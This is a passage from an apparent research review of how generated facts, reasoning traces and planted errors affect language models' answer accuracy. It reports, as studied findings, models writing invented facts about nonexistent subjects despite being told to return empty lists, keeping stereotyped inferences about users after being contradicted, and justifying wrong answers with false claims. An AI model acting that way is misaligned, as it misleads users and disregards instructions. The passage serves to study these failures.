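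The false statements were also clustered. At least one of the five statements was factual on 96.3% of the questions, so all five were false on one or two of the 40. Those questions account for about two thirds of all the false statements. As in the illustrative model, this clustering makes accuracy less likely to fall. The sample is small and includes only questions on which the statements made a difference, but it suggests that length and redundancy explain these curves better than falsehood does.

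Cao and Jiang also examined 40 wrong answers that UnifiedQA gave after reading the statements, and blamed unsuitable statements for 20% of them. Most of these errors began with captions that left out details of the picture. GPT-3 then wrote about something the picture didn't show, so its statements could mislead UnifiedQA even when they were true.

Irrelevant facts can greatly reduce accuracy on their own, so a drop in accuracy as facts are added is not by itself evidence of hallucination. *NLKI* (2025) tested small models that answer questions about images, using retrieved facts instead of generated ones. Accuracy on a dataset called CRIC fell from 73.0% with the question alone to 38.3% with five retrieved facts. Many of the facts had little to do with the question or with one another, and their relevance declined as their number grew.

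### Premises written to fit a known conclusion

In two studies of arguments with missing premises, scores mostly rose as the model generated more premises, but the model in both studies had already been given the conclusion. In one of them, Feng and Hunter had DeepSeek write one to three linking premises. A program then translated all the sentences into logical formulas, treating two parts of the formulas as the same if their wording was similar enough, and a logic solver checked whether the conclusion followed.

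The table gives the percentage of valid arguments that the system recognised, out of 250 in each collection. One collection consists of short stories with a gap in the middle, and the other of arguments from debates.

| Premises added | None | The dataset's own | One generated | Two generated | Three generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 49.6 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 71.6 |
| Debate arguments | 27.6 | 29.2 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 56.0 |

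The generated premises raised recognition much more than the datasets' own correct premises, which raised it by only about two points. This is probably because DeepSeek's premises could match the wording of the claim, and similar wording makes the program more likely to recognize a claim, so even an invented premise with matching words counts as a success.

The method also makes a fall in the score unlikely as premises are added. In classical logic, an extra premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so a longer list can usually only help the solver reach the claim. A system could score well in this table by accepting every argument. Feng and Hunter checked for this by also testing DeepSeek's second chains, which led to a conclusion that contradicted the claim or was neutral towards it. The system's score for rejecting these chains stayed about level as they grew from one step to three,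 at 0.72 to 0.75 for the stories and 0.70 to 0.72 for the debate arguments, so it didn't simply accept more of everything.

These second chains also show why a fluent chain is weak evidence for its conclusion. One story begins with Jane, a piano teacher, and ends with her spending the morning with coffee and a book. The dataset's helpful premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day, and its unhelpful premise is that two of them arrived early. Both are plausible, and the opening doesn't indicate which is true.

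*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) tested longer chains, using 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The first statement supported the second in a third of the pairs, opposed it in another third, and was unrelated to it in the rest. The system had to identify the relationship, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. It was right at best 42.6% of the time without generated premises and 51.2% with one.

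They then had DeepSeek write six-step chains and gave the system the first step, the first two, and so on up to five. They dropped the sixth step because it often repeated the claim. Accuracy rose from 42.6% with one step to 55.5% with four, then dipped slightly with five, by too little to count as evidence of a decline.

Using only the first step of a long chain did no better than the best result without any premises, while a single premise written to bridge the whole gap provided about two thirds of the largest gain. Completing the link therefore mattered more than the number of premises. In one example, the system has to connect "Landfills also produce a lot of odor" with the claim that landfills are a bad way to handle waste. The single generated premise is that odor is a negative environmental impact. The six-step chain starts with "Odor indicates poor waste decomposition" and proceeds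 through harmful gases, air pollution and human health to inadequate waste management. The first step alone falls far short of the claim. It is also doubtful and fits badly with the second step, in which decomposition itself releases harmful gases, but the system had no way to detect these problems.

DeepSeek had even more help in this study, because the prompt also told it whether the first statement supported or opposed the second. It wrote no premises for unrelated pairs, and the system classified 63% of those correctly at every chain length. The study therefore leaves out the cases in which invented premises could have done the most harm. Given two unrelated statements and no label, a model might well invent a connection between them, and longer chains would give it more chances to do so. The rising curve shows that extra steps can help a system reconstruct a relationship someone has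 already identified, but not that they would help a model discover one.

### Knowing which fact is missing

A model that has to answer without knowing the conclusion must first work out what kind of fact it needs. Katz, Geva and Berant (2022), in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, tested this step separately. They define an implicit relation as a pair of something in the question and its relevant property. For the statement "If you play a cello you cannot join the marching band", the pair is the cello and its playing posture. The pair doesn't include the fact that people usually play the cello sitting down.

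Human annotators provided such pairs for 615 questions and statements in three datasets, including StrategyQA. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model recovered 53–59% of the relations in the test questions. It recovered 19–33% when given only the relevant concepts instead of the whole question, so it wasn't just listing the properties that people usually associate with those concepts.

Giving GPT-3 the relations hardly improved its answers. Katz and colleagues compared its accuracy with the question alone, with relations it inferred itself, and with the annotators' relations. The annotators' relations did not improve accuracy on any of the three datasets. The inferred ones improved it by a statistically significant 4.5 points on CommonsenseQA 2.0, but not on the other two. Since the annotators' relations did not help on CommonsenseQA 2.0, that gain may have come from something other than the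 accuracy of the inferred relations. On all three datasets, the share of relations that GPT-3 recovered for a question had almost no correlation with whether it answered correctly, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.06.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be in retrieving the facts and reasoning with them. For example, a model might correctly decide that it needs the density of a pear and then write 0.6.

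### Experiments on more recent models

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the number of generated facts and then measure the accuracy of the answers. *KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one. In its system, a model writes facts from memory, each as a subject, a relation and an object, before searching a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The researchers varied the number of facts from 0 to 45. Accuracy was highest with 15 facts and lower with 45.

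The model uses its unverified facts mainly to decide where to search, and the database can make up for some of its errors, so this isn't a pure test of those facts. In a separate test, Zhao, Yang and colleagues removed the database search, leaving DeepSeek-V3 with only its own facts. It still averaged 67% accuracy on four datasets, compared with 46% without the method. Generated facts can therefore help a model much stronger than T5. But one of the largest gains, from 23.0% to 60.4%, came on questions that need only one fact. Such questions have no gap between premises to fill, so something else in the prompts may have contributed.

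Smaller before-and-after comparisons have given mixed results. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) tested how well a model completed entries in a knowledge base before and after generated facts about each entry's subject were added to the prompt. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct entries that it finds), rose from 0.148 to 0.151. When the model retried after wrong attempts, and the prompt showed those attempts instead of correct examples, the score with generated facts was 0.136. Whether extra facts help may depend on what else the prompt contains.

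Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured the quality of the generated facts instead of the answers that rest on them. They prompted models to write all they could about 500 subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia, varied the suggested number of facts, and checked a sample of the output against Wikipedia and other web pages. Moving from the smallest suggested range to larger ones lowered the share of supported facts from 77.7% to 71–73% for GPT-5.4 and from 68.6% to 49–55% for DeepSeek V3.2.

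The longer lists also had higher recall, meaning they contained a larger share of the reference facts. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%. Its F1 rose from 0.327 to 0.402 at a moderate length and then levelled off, while DeepSeek's peaked at 0.371 and then slipped to about 0.35. But F1 doesn't measure whether a longer list would lead to better answers. For a question that needs one obscure fact, extra recall may be worth many errors. If the model relies on everything in the list, one more false statement may reduce accuracy more than several extra true ones improve it.

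The fall in support may overstate the growth in falsehoods. A longer list probably contains more obscure facts, which the reference pages are less likely to mention even when they are true. The check is also imperfect. When Giordano and Razniewski applied it to facts taken from Wikipedia itself, it found support for only 91.5% of them.

They also asked the models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and told them to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know. GPT-5.4 still wrote 213 facts about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 facts about 43, or about 45 per subject. When a question rests on a false assumption, every fact the model generates can be false.

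More reasoning can also lead a model to state more facts. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, it wrote 23 facts per subject instead of 11. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while the share of facts that were supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 changed little overall. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia written from a model's memory, a larger reasoning budget lowered the precision of GPT-5 mini's articles in all four settings tested. *LLMpedia* attributes this to longer reasoning adding speculative detail.

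A model that finds more premises can also name more wrong ones when it only has to choose from a list. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) gave models a record of a software design decision and a list of earlier decisions from the same project, and asked them to pick out the premises, which were the earlier decisions that the new one depended on. Sixteen of these premises were implicit, meaning the record didn't refer to them. Turning on reasoning raised the share of implicit premises that Qwen3.8-27B found from 67% to 94%, but its overall precision fell from 68% to 62%, and its F1 barely changed, from 0.756 to 0.750.

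Part of this gain came from making more guesses. Sandulu and colleagues compared Qwen with a method that just counts shared words, and let that method name as many premises as Qwen did in each condition. The word-counting method's recall of implicit premises rose from 33% to 52%, an increase 69% as large as Qwen's, although it did no reasoning. Qwen's gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reasoning raised Gemma4-26B's F1 from 0.754 to 0.796 while the number of premises it named grew only slightly, but this gain wasn't significant either.

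The model that named more premises found fewer of the correct ones. With the same information, the older Llama-3.1-8B named 8.5 premises per decision, although the annotators had agreed on only about one. Llama found 75% of the correct premises, and 91% of the premises it named were wrong. Qwen without reasoning found 85% of the correct premises while naming 1.3 per decision.

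## Studies of the facts that models recall while reasoning

In its trace, a reasoning model often states facts that nobody asked it to list. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether these facts help the model answer. They then checked the facts with web search and compared the answers that followed true facts with those that followed false ones.

### Reasoning about questions that need only one fact

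The study used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so each model had the same parametric knowledge in both conditions. They answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models had no access to search.

Most of these questions can be answered without an intermediate fact. "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" only needs a date, whereas working out whether a pear floats requires a density and a rule. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions are labelled as single-step, and all the EntityQuestions templates are single-step too. A reasoning trace might therefore seem unable to help.

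Reasoning nevertheless helped every model on both sets. Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The advantage of reasoning often grew with k, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Pass@k can be high even when most of a model's answers are wrong. A correct answer that appears in only 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

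The gains were no larger on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. Few questions had these labels, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve facts rather than break questions down.

### Traces with no content

Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong year for Pennington's induction (2019) with reasoning off and the correct year (2018) with reasoning on. Its reasoning trace only restated the question and outlined a web search that the model couldn't carry out. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes adds computation, so the extra text might have helped regardless of its content.

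To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered with this dummy trace in its context. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with no reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

Reasoning mode alone might improve the model's performance, for instance because its training used that mode more often. To test this, a control used a short dummy trace with a single "Let me think." The full-length dummy traces consistently beat this control, so the additional length helped. On the Pennington question, the model gave the right year after the long dummy trace and a wrong year after the short one.

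For single attempts, the dummy traces account for most of the benefit of reasoning. In a later analysis that dropped a few questions from each set, ordinary traces gave 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Even if the model had always answered the dropped questions correctly, the dummy traces would account for about 60% of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to recalled facts, but they base this on pass@k over many attempts, where dummy traces of every length did worse than ordinary ones.

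They also varied the length of the dummy trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit generally grew until the input reached 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Performance can rise and then fall with length even when a trace contains no facts, so a similar curve for ordinary traces doesn't by itself show that hallucinated inferences caused the fall.

This result has limits of its own. The measure of benefit was a weighted average of the relative gain in pass@k:

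Ω = Σ k · (on_k − off_k)/off_k ÷ Σ k

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with and without the trace, and k runs from 1 to 100. Values of k above 50 get three quarters of the weight, so Ω is a poor measure of how often the first answer is right. The model also doesn't normally write thousands of tokens of one repeated sentence, and an ordinary trace of the same length might do less harm.

### Lists of recalled facts

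To isolate the effect of content, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the factual statements from each reasoning trace. They then removed facts that only restated the question and statements that directly gave either the correct answer or the answer the model went on to choose. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the question again using the remaining facts. In one condition these facts replaced the reasoning trace, and in the other they appeared in the prompt with reasoning turned off. Each condition had a control that used meaningless text of about the same length.

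Both kinds of list raised pass@k considerably more than their controls. With reasoning off, the list provided most of the gain that full reasoning does. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with a list worked just as well and used far fewer tokens.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

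Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, meaning that related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. In the Nepal example, the list may also work more like a set of premises, because it records how far the count has got.

A list of facts can also reveal the answer by mentioning it in another context. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the correct or chosen answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerable.

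They did not remove false facts from these lists. The gains are therefore net of any harm the false facts did, so on these questions unverified facts helped more than they hurt. To test the harm directly, researchers could replace a true fact in a list with a false one and change nothing else, much as others have planted errors in reasoning.

### Accuracy after true and false facts

To estimate how false facts affect accuracy, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash, now with access to search, to check each fact separately in the 100 traces for each question. They left out traces that stated no facts or contained a fact that Gemini couldn't judge. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect.

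On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated traces. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) call this the "hallucination trap" in *Thinking to recall*, a summary for Google Research. But traces with a false fact often still led to the right answer, and most clean traces on SimpleQA-Verified led to a wrong answer.

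Because the extraction had already removed statements of the final answer, a wrong answer did not automatically count as a false fact. But the verifier was instructed to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as hallucinations. Such facts are probably more common on hard questions. The researchers checked only ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand, and agreed with all of them. If a quarter of all "incorrect" labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about 6% of the time.

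Question difficulty is a larger problem for the overall comparison. A model is likely to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers on hard questions, even if the false facts don't cause the wrong answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 90 clean traces and 10 hallucinated ones on an easy question, and 10 clean traces and 90 hallucinated ones on a hard question. On the easy question, clean traces are right 80% of the time and hallucinated ones 68%. On the hard question, the figures are 20% and 17%. Pooling all 200 traces gives an accuracy of 74% for clean traces and 22% for hallucinated ones. The pooled gap is 52 points, although the gap is 12 points on the easy question and 3 on the hard one. The rest is a composition effect, which comes from the mix of questions in each group.

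### Comparing traces for the same question

Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those on which the model was always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

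If the first line passes through the origin, hallucinated traces are 84% as likely as clean ones to lead to the right answer. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time after clean traces would then get it right about 50% of the time after hallucinated ones. In the pooled figures, hallucinated traces were only 64% as likely to do so on SimpleQA-Verified and 45% as likely on EntityQuestions. Much of the pooled gap therefore seems to come from differences between questions.

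Even these slopes may overstate the effect, because random variation in the clean-trace accuracies flattens an ordinary fitted line. Suppose that false facts do no harm and that the questions' true accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The expected slope is then 0.83, rather than 1, if the researchers estimate each clean accuracy from ten traces, and 0.96 if they use fifty. Many questions presumably had more than ten clean traces, so the variation probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the average difference between the two accuracies would have been easier to interpret.

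The comparison also can't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers observed the traces and did not insert false facts at random. On one attempt, for example, a model might confuse a person with a namesake and give both a false date of birth and the wrong spouse, in which case correcting the date would not correct the spouse. The model may also have reached a wrong answer early and then generated facts that fit it.

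A trace with more facts is more likely to contain at least one that is false, and so to count as hallucinated. If the model writes more facts on harder questions, longer traces will more often be hallucinated and end in a wrong answer, even if the false facts don't cause the errors. Comparing traces with the same number of facts would reduce this problem.

### The gain from choosing clean traces

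Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only traces that state facts, or only those whose facts are all correct. For each question, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen trace gives the right answer, both within each of these groups and among all traces.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
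| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The total gains are 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. Much of the improvement comes from choosing traces that state any facts at all. Excluding traces with false facts adds only 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

These smaller numbers are a better guide to the benefit of filtering than the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points, because every question counts equally in all three rows. They are averages over many questions, including some that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If about half of the fact-stating traces contained a false fact, a gain of 1.1 points would mean that clean traces were roughly 2 points more accurate than hallucinated ones for the same question. The estimate leaves out 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other because they were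 missing at least one kind of trace. A system could not use this method on a question with no clean traces.

The method would also take a lot of computation, since it requires generating several traces per question and searching for every fact in them. A system with web search could often look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues instead suggest using the result in training, by rewarding models for factually supported steps.

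### Which facts reasoning recovers

Recalling related facts should help most when the model has stored the answer but can't easily retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

A fact counted as encoded, or stored in the model, if the model could supply it with reasoning off after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, cut just before the answer. A fact counted as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, two questions asked in different words where the band first played, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In each test, the model had to be right in more than half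 of its gradable attempts.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5–15% of the facts that they hadn't encoded (5–20% according to another passage in the paper). For the strongest models, the recovery rate for unencoded facts is based on only about 40 to 110 facts, which is 2–5% of the 2,150 tested.

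Reasoning helped most with rare facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points on the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on the most visited fifth. It also helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points).

With reasoning on, the models trained to reason were more consistently right across repeated attempts at the same question. This points to better recall rather than just more varied guessing, which could produce some gains of this kind because a model that tries many answers is more likely to hit the right one eventually.

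The share of useful inferred facts therefore probably depends on what the model has stored. Related facts may help a model recall an answer it has encoded. If it hasn't encoded the answer, more facts are less likely to help, and each can still be false. Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on correct answers about facts the model hasn't encoded may encourage hallucination, because these answers can be educated guesses. They did not check the facts in the traces, so their study doesn't show how many were false. A model also needs a way to determine whether it has encoded the answer. Calderon and Yona (2026) note in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that it remains unclear when a model should use reasoning.

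### Inferences about users that build up over time

A fact that a model infers for one answer can also influence later conversations, because some assistants keep notes about their users and the guess may enter those notes. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) built MirageBench to measure how often models make such guesses. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then had the models do six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home.

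One user is a software engineer who climbs and has a cat. A model might infer from this that the user enjoys climbing, which the facts support, or that the user has a modern apartment, which they don't. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified 143,616 such claims and judged 35–49% of each model's claims unsupported, meaning they rested on a stereotype or on nothing at all. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which were unsupported.

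An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The engineer, for example, may well live in a modern apartment. Some of the tasks also call for invention. The share of unsupported claims was 27% for gifts but 58% for descriptions of the user's home, which usually couldn't be inferred from the three facts. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer about the user, the judge marked only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a narrower category than "unsupported", but the difference suggests that the models guess much more freely when a task needs details.

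Models that made more claims did not always have a higher share of unsupported ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro made 12,958 claims, of which 35.1% were unsupported, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4-nano made only 7,790, of which 37.6% were unsupported.

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model update a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed 0.4–5% of their entries between rounds, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of theirs.

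Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 inferred in the second round that the user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept this inference after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh round.

The pilot covered only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some build-up of entries was inevitable. The counts also include reasonable inferences. The models' failure to withdraw contradicted entries is more informative, because the prompt allowed them to withdraw those entries. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the growing profiles made later answers worse.

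### False facts that enter the weights

False facts in a trace may also have effects beyond the conversation if the trace is used in training. Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt a question several times and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. This makes the model more likely to generate everything in a rewarded attempt again, including any false statements in its trace.

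In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn these false statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families on two sets of questions. TriviaQA asks about general knowledge, and QuALITY asks about particular stories and articles, which the models had been trained on in an earlier stage.

When the model reached the right answer, the researchers looked for a false fact in its trace and wrote a multiple-choice question that counted the false fact as the answer. For example, a model might correctly name Mount Everest but first state that the mountain is in Arizona. The question would then ask where Mount Everest is and offer Arizona as one of four options. The researchers compared how often the model picked the false fact before the reward and in later versions.

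On average, the models picked rewarded false facts 4.83 points more often after training. For false facts from questions that weren't used in training, the increase was 0.17 points. The effect persisted when the models went through the training questions a second time. A KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on QuALITY.

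On TriviaQA, the models learned false facts that they had immediately retracted within the trace almost as strongly as those they did not retract. The difference was no more than 0.18 points for any model. A correction may therefore protect the current answer without preventing the model from learning the error.

The effect was generally strongest on hard questions. The training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at a question with each other, so a rare success counts for more. With eight attempts and a right-or-wrong reward, a success gets a weight of 2.65 if it is the only one and 0.38 if it is one of seven. Training reinforces any false fact in the only successful trace as strongly as the right answer.

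A trace can contain many of these false facts and still end in the right answer. In samples of 200 correctly answered traces per model and question set, 27–55% of sentences contained a false fact. The samples came from the traces used to build the test, each of which had already yielded at least one false fact, so the share in all successful traces is probably lower.

A multiple-choice test can overstate how likely a model is to generate a fact in ordinary use. Calderon and colleagues found that models can often pick the correct answer from several options when they can't generate it. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this limit. They also measured the probability that the models would generate the false facts in response to the original questions. It rose sharply after the reward, with no comparable rise for facts from the unused questions. The models also chose "None of the above" 7.23 points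 less often after the reward when it replaced one of the other options.

The researchers examined 200 TriviaQA test questions by hand, and in 39 of them the true answer happened to be among the options. During training, the number of times the models chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while the number of times they chose the false fact rose from 8 to 14.

During the same training, the models' accuracy on new questions increased by an average of about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA after two passes through the data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement. In a survey from the month before, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison showing that an intervention improved reasoning while making a model less factual. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment comes closer to such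 a comparison, but it measures how strongly models retain particular false facts. The training could still make what the models tell users more accurate overall.

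## Experiments that plant a false step in the reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues only observed traces, so they could not show that false facts in a trace cause wrong answers. Researchers can test this by planting the error themselves. They take a trace the model has written, alter or insert one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. They then compare the resulting answers with those from untouched runs. For the pear question, they could replace "this pear is slightly less dense than water" with "this pear is denser than water" and count how often the model answers that the pear sinks.

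Any change to the reasoning might alter the model's answer, even if it adds nothing false. A careful experiment therefore also tests a harmless change, such as inserting a true step written by another model.

### Snowballing

In the best-known early experiment, the models made the first error themselves. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that take several steps to work out. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model makes an early mistake and then makes further false claims that it can recognise as false when asked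 about them separately.

The models answered 500 questions in each of three tasks. They had to judge whether a number is prime, whether a series of listed flights connects two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college.

| Task | Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
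| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 64–69% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |

(The range for ChatGPT on senators reflects a mismatch between the count and the percentage in the paper.)

The error rates are so high partly because every question within a task had the same correct answer. All the numbers were prime, for example, so a model that tended to answer "not prime" would get most of them wrong. The recognition rates may also be too high, because the correct reply to a question about a false claim was "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes.

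In the original replies, the false claims came after the answer, so they can't have caused it. When the models reasoned before answering, they made far fewer errors, but a false claim could serve as a premise for the answer. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had only two. It then chose the invented flight as the only one that could lead to the destination. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 involved a false claim that it could separately recognise as false.

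Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% for the largest. After an unsupported claim, these rates were about 80% and 50%, or 1.08 and 1.71 times as high. The largest model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations, but its rate rose more after an unsupported claim, by about 21 percentage points compared with 6 for the smallest.

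A model may make two unsupported claims in a row simply because it knows little about that part of the topic. Chakrabarti tried to test whether the first claim causes the second by adjusting the model's next-word probabilities so that their disagreement with a stronger model's varied less. Making this adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. However, the adjustment uses information from the stronger model and leaves the first claim in place, so this result doesn't show that the first claim caused the second. When Zhao and colleagues planted a false first claim in biographies, the accuracy of later claims hardly changed.

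### Mistakes inserted into a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted mistakes in a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the model's answer at all. Their model had 175 billion parameters and usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from the altered sentence.

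In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The altered sentence in the reasoning gave 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It could have caught the mistake by rereading the question.

The table shows roughly how often a mistake changed the answer, averaged over the mistake's position in the chain, and how accurate the model was when it answered without reasoning.

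| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 20% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 7% |

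The mistakes changed the answer most often on the tasks the model was worst at without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its written steps when it can't answer directly. Chance probably explains some of the changes too. They compared each new answer with the original answer rather than with a fresh continuation of the unaltered chain, and a model that gets only 43% of algebra problems right even with reasoning will often give a different answer on a second attempt. A changed answer is also not necessarily wrong.

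Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often reasoning changed each model's answer, not by planting mistakes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter one. Across tasks, this measure closely tracks sensitivity to planted mistakes, so the result indirectly suggests that larger models depend less on their written steps when a task is easy for them.

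### Irrelevant statements

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. The equivalent for the pear question would be to add that the pear cost 40 cents. Taking a majority vote over several solutions improved accuracy, as did adding an instruction to the prompt to ignore irrelevant information.

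A statement about a different subject can even help if it is closely related to the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B completing the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top completions included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, they shifted to "Spanish" and related words. Unrelated sentences slightly lowered the score of the correct word. An experimenter who plants a sentence that is both false and unrelated therefore can't tell whether its falsehood or its irrelevance caused a drop in accuracy.

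### Recovery in reasoning models

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often fail to recover from planted errors, even though they often write "Wait" and revise what they have written. The study tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding questions. Each model's reasoning began with one of four kinds of planted text: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the question itself. The model could then continue reasoning with no limit on length.

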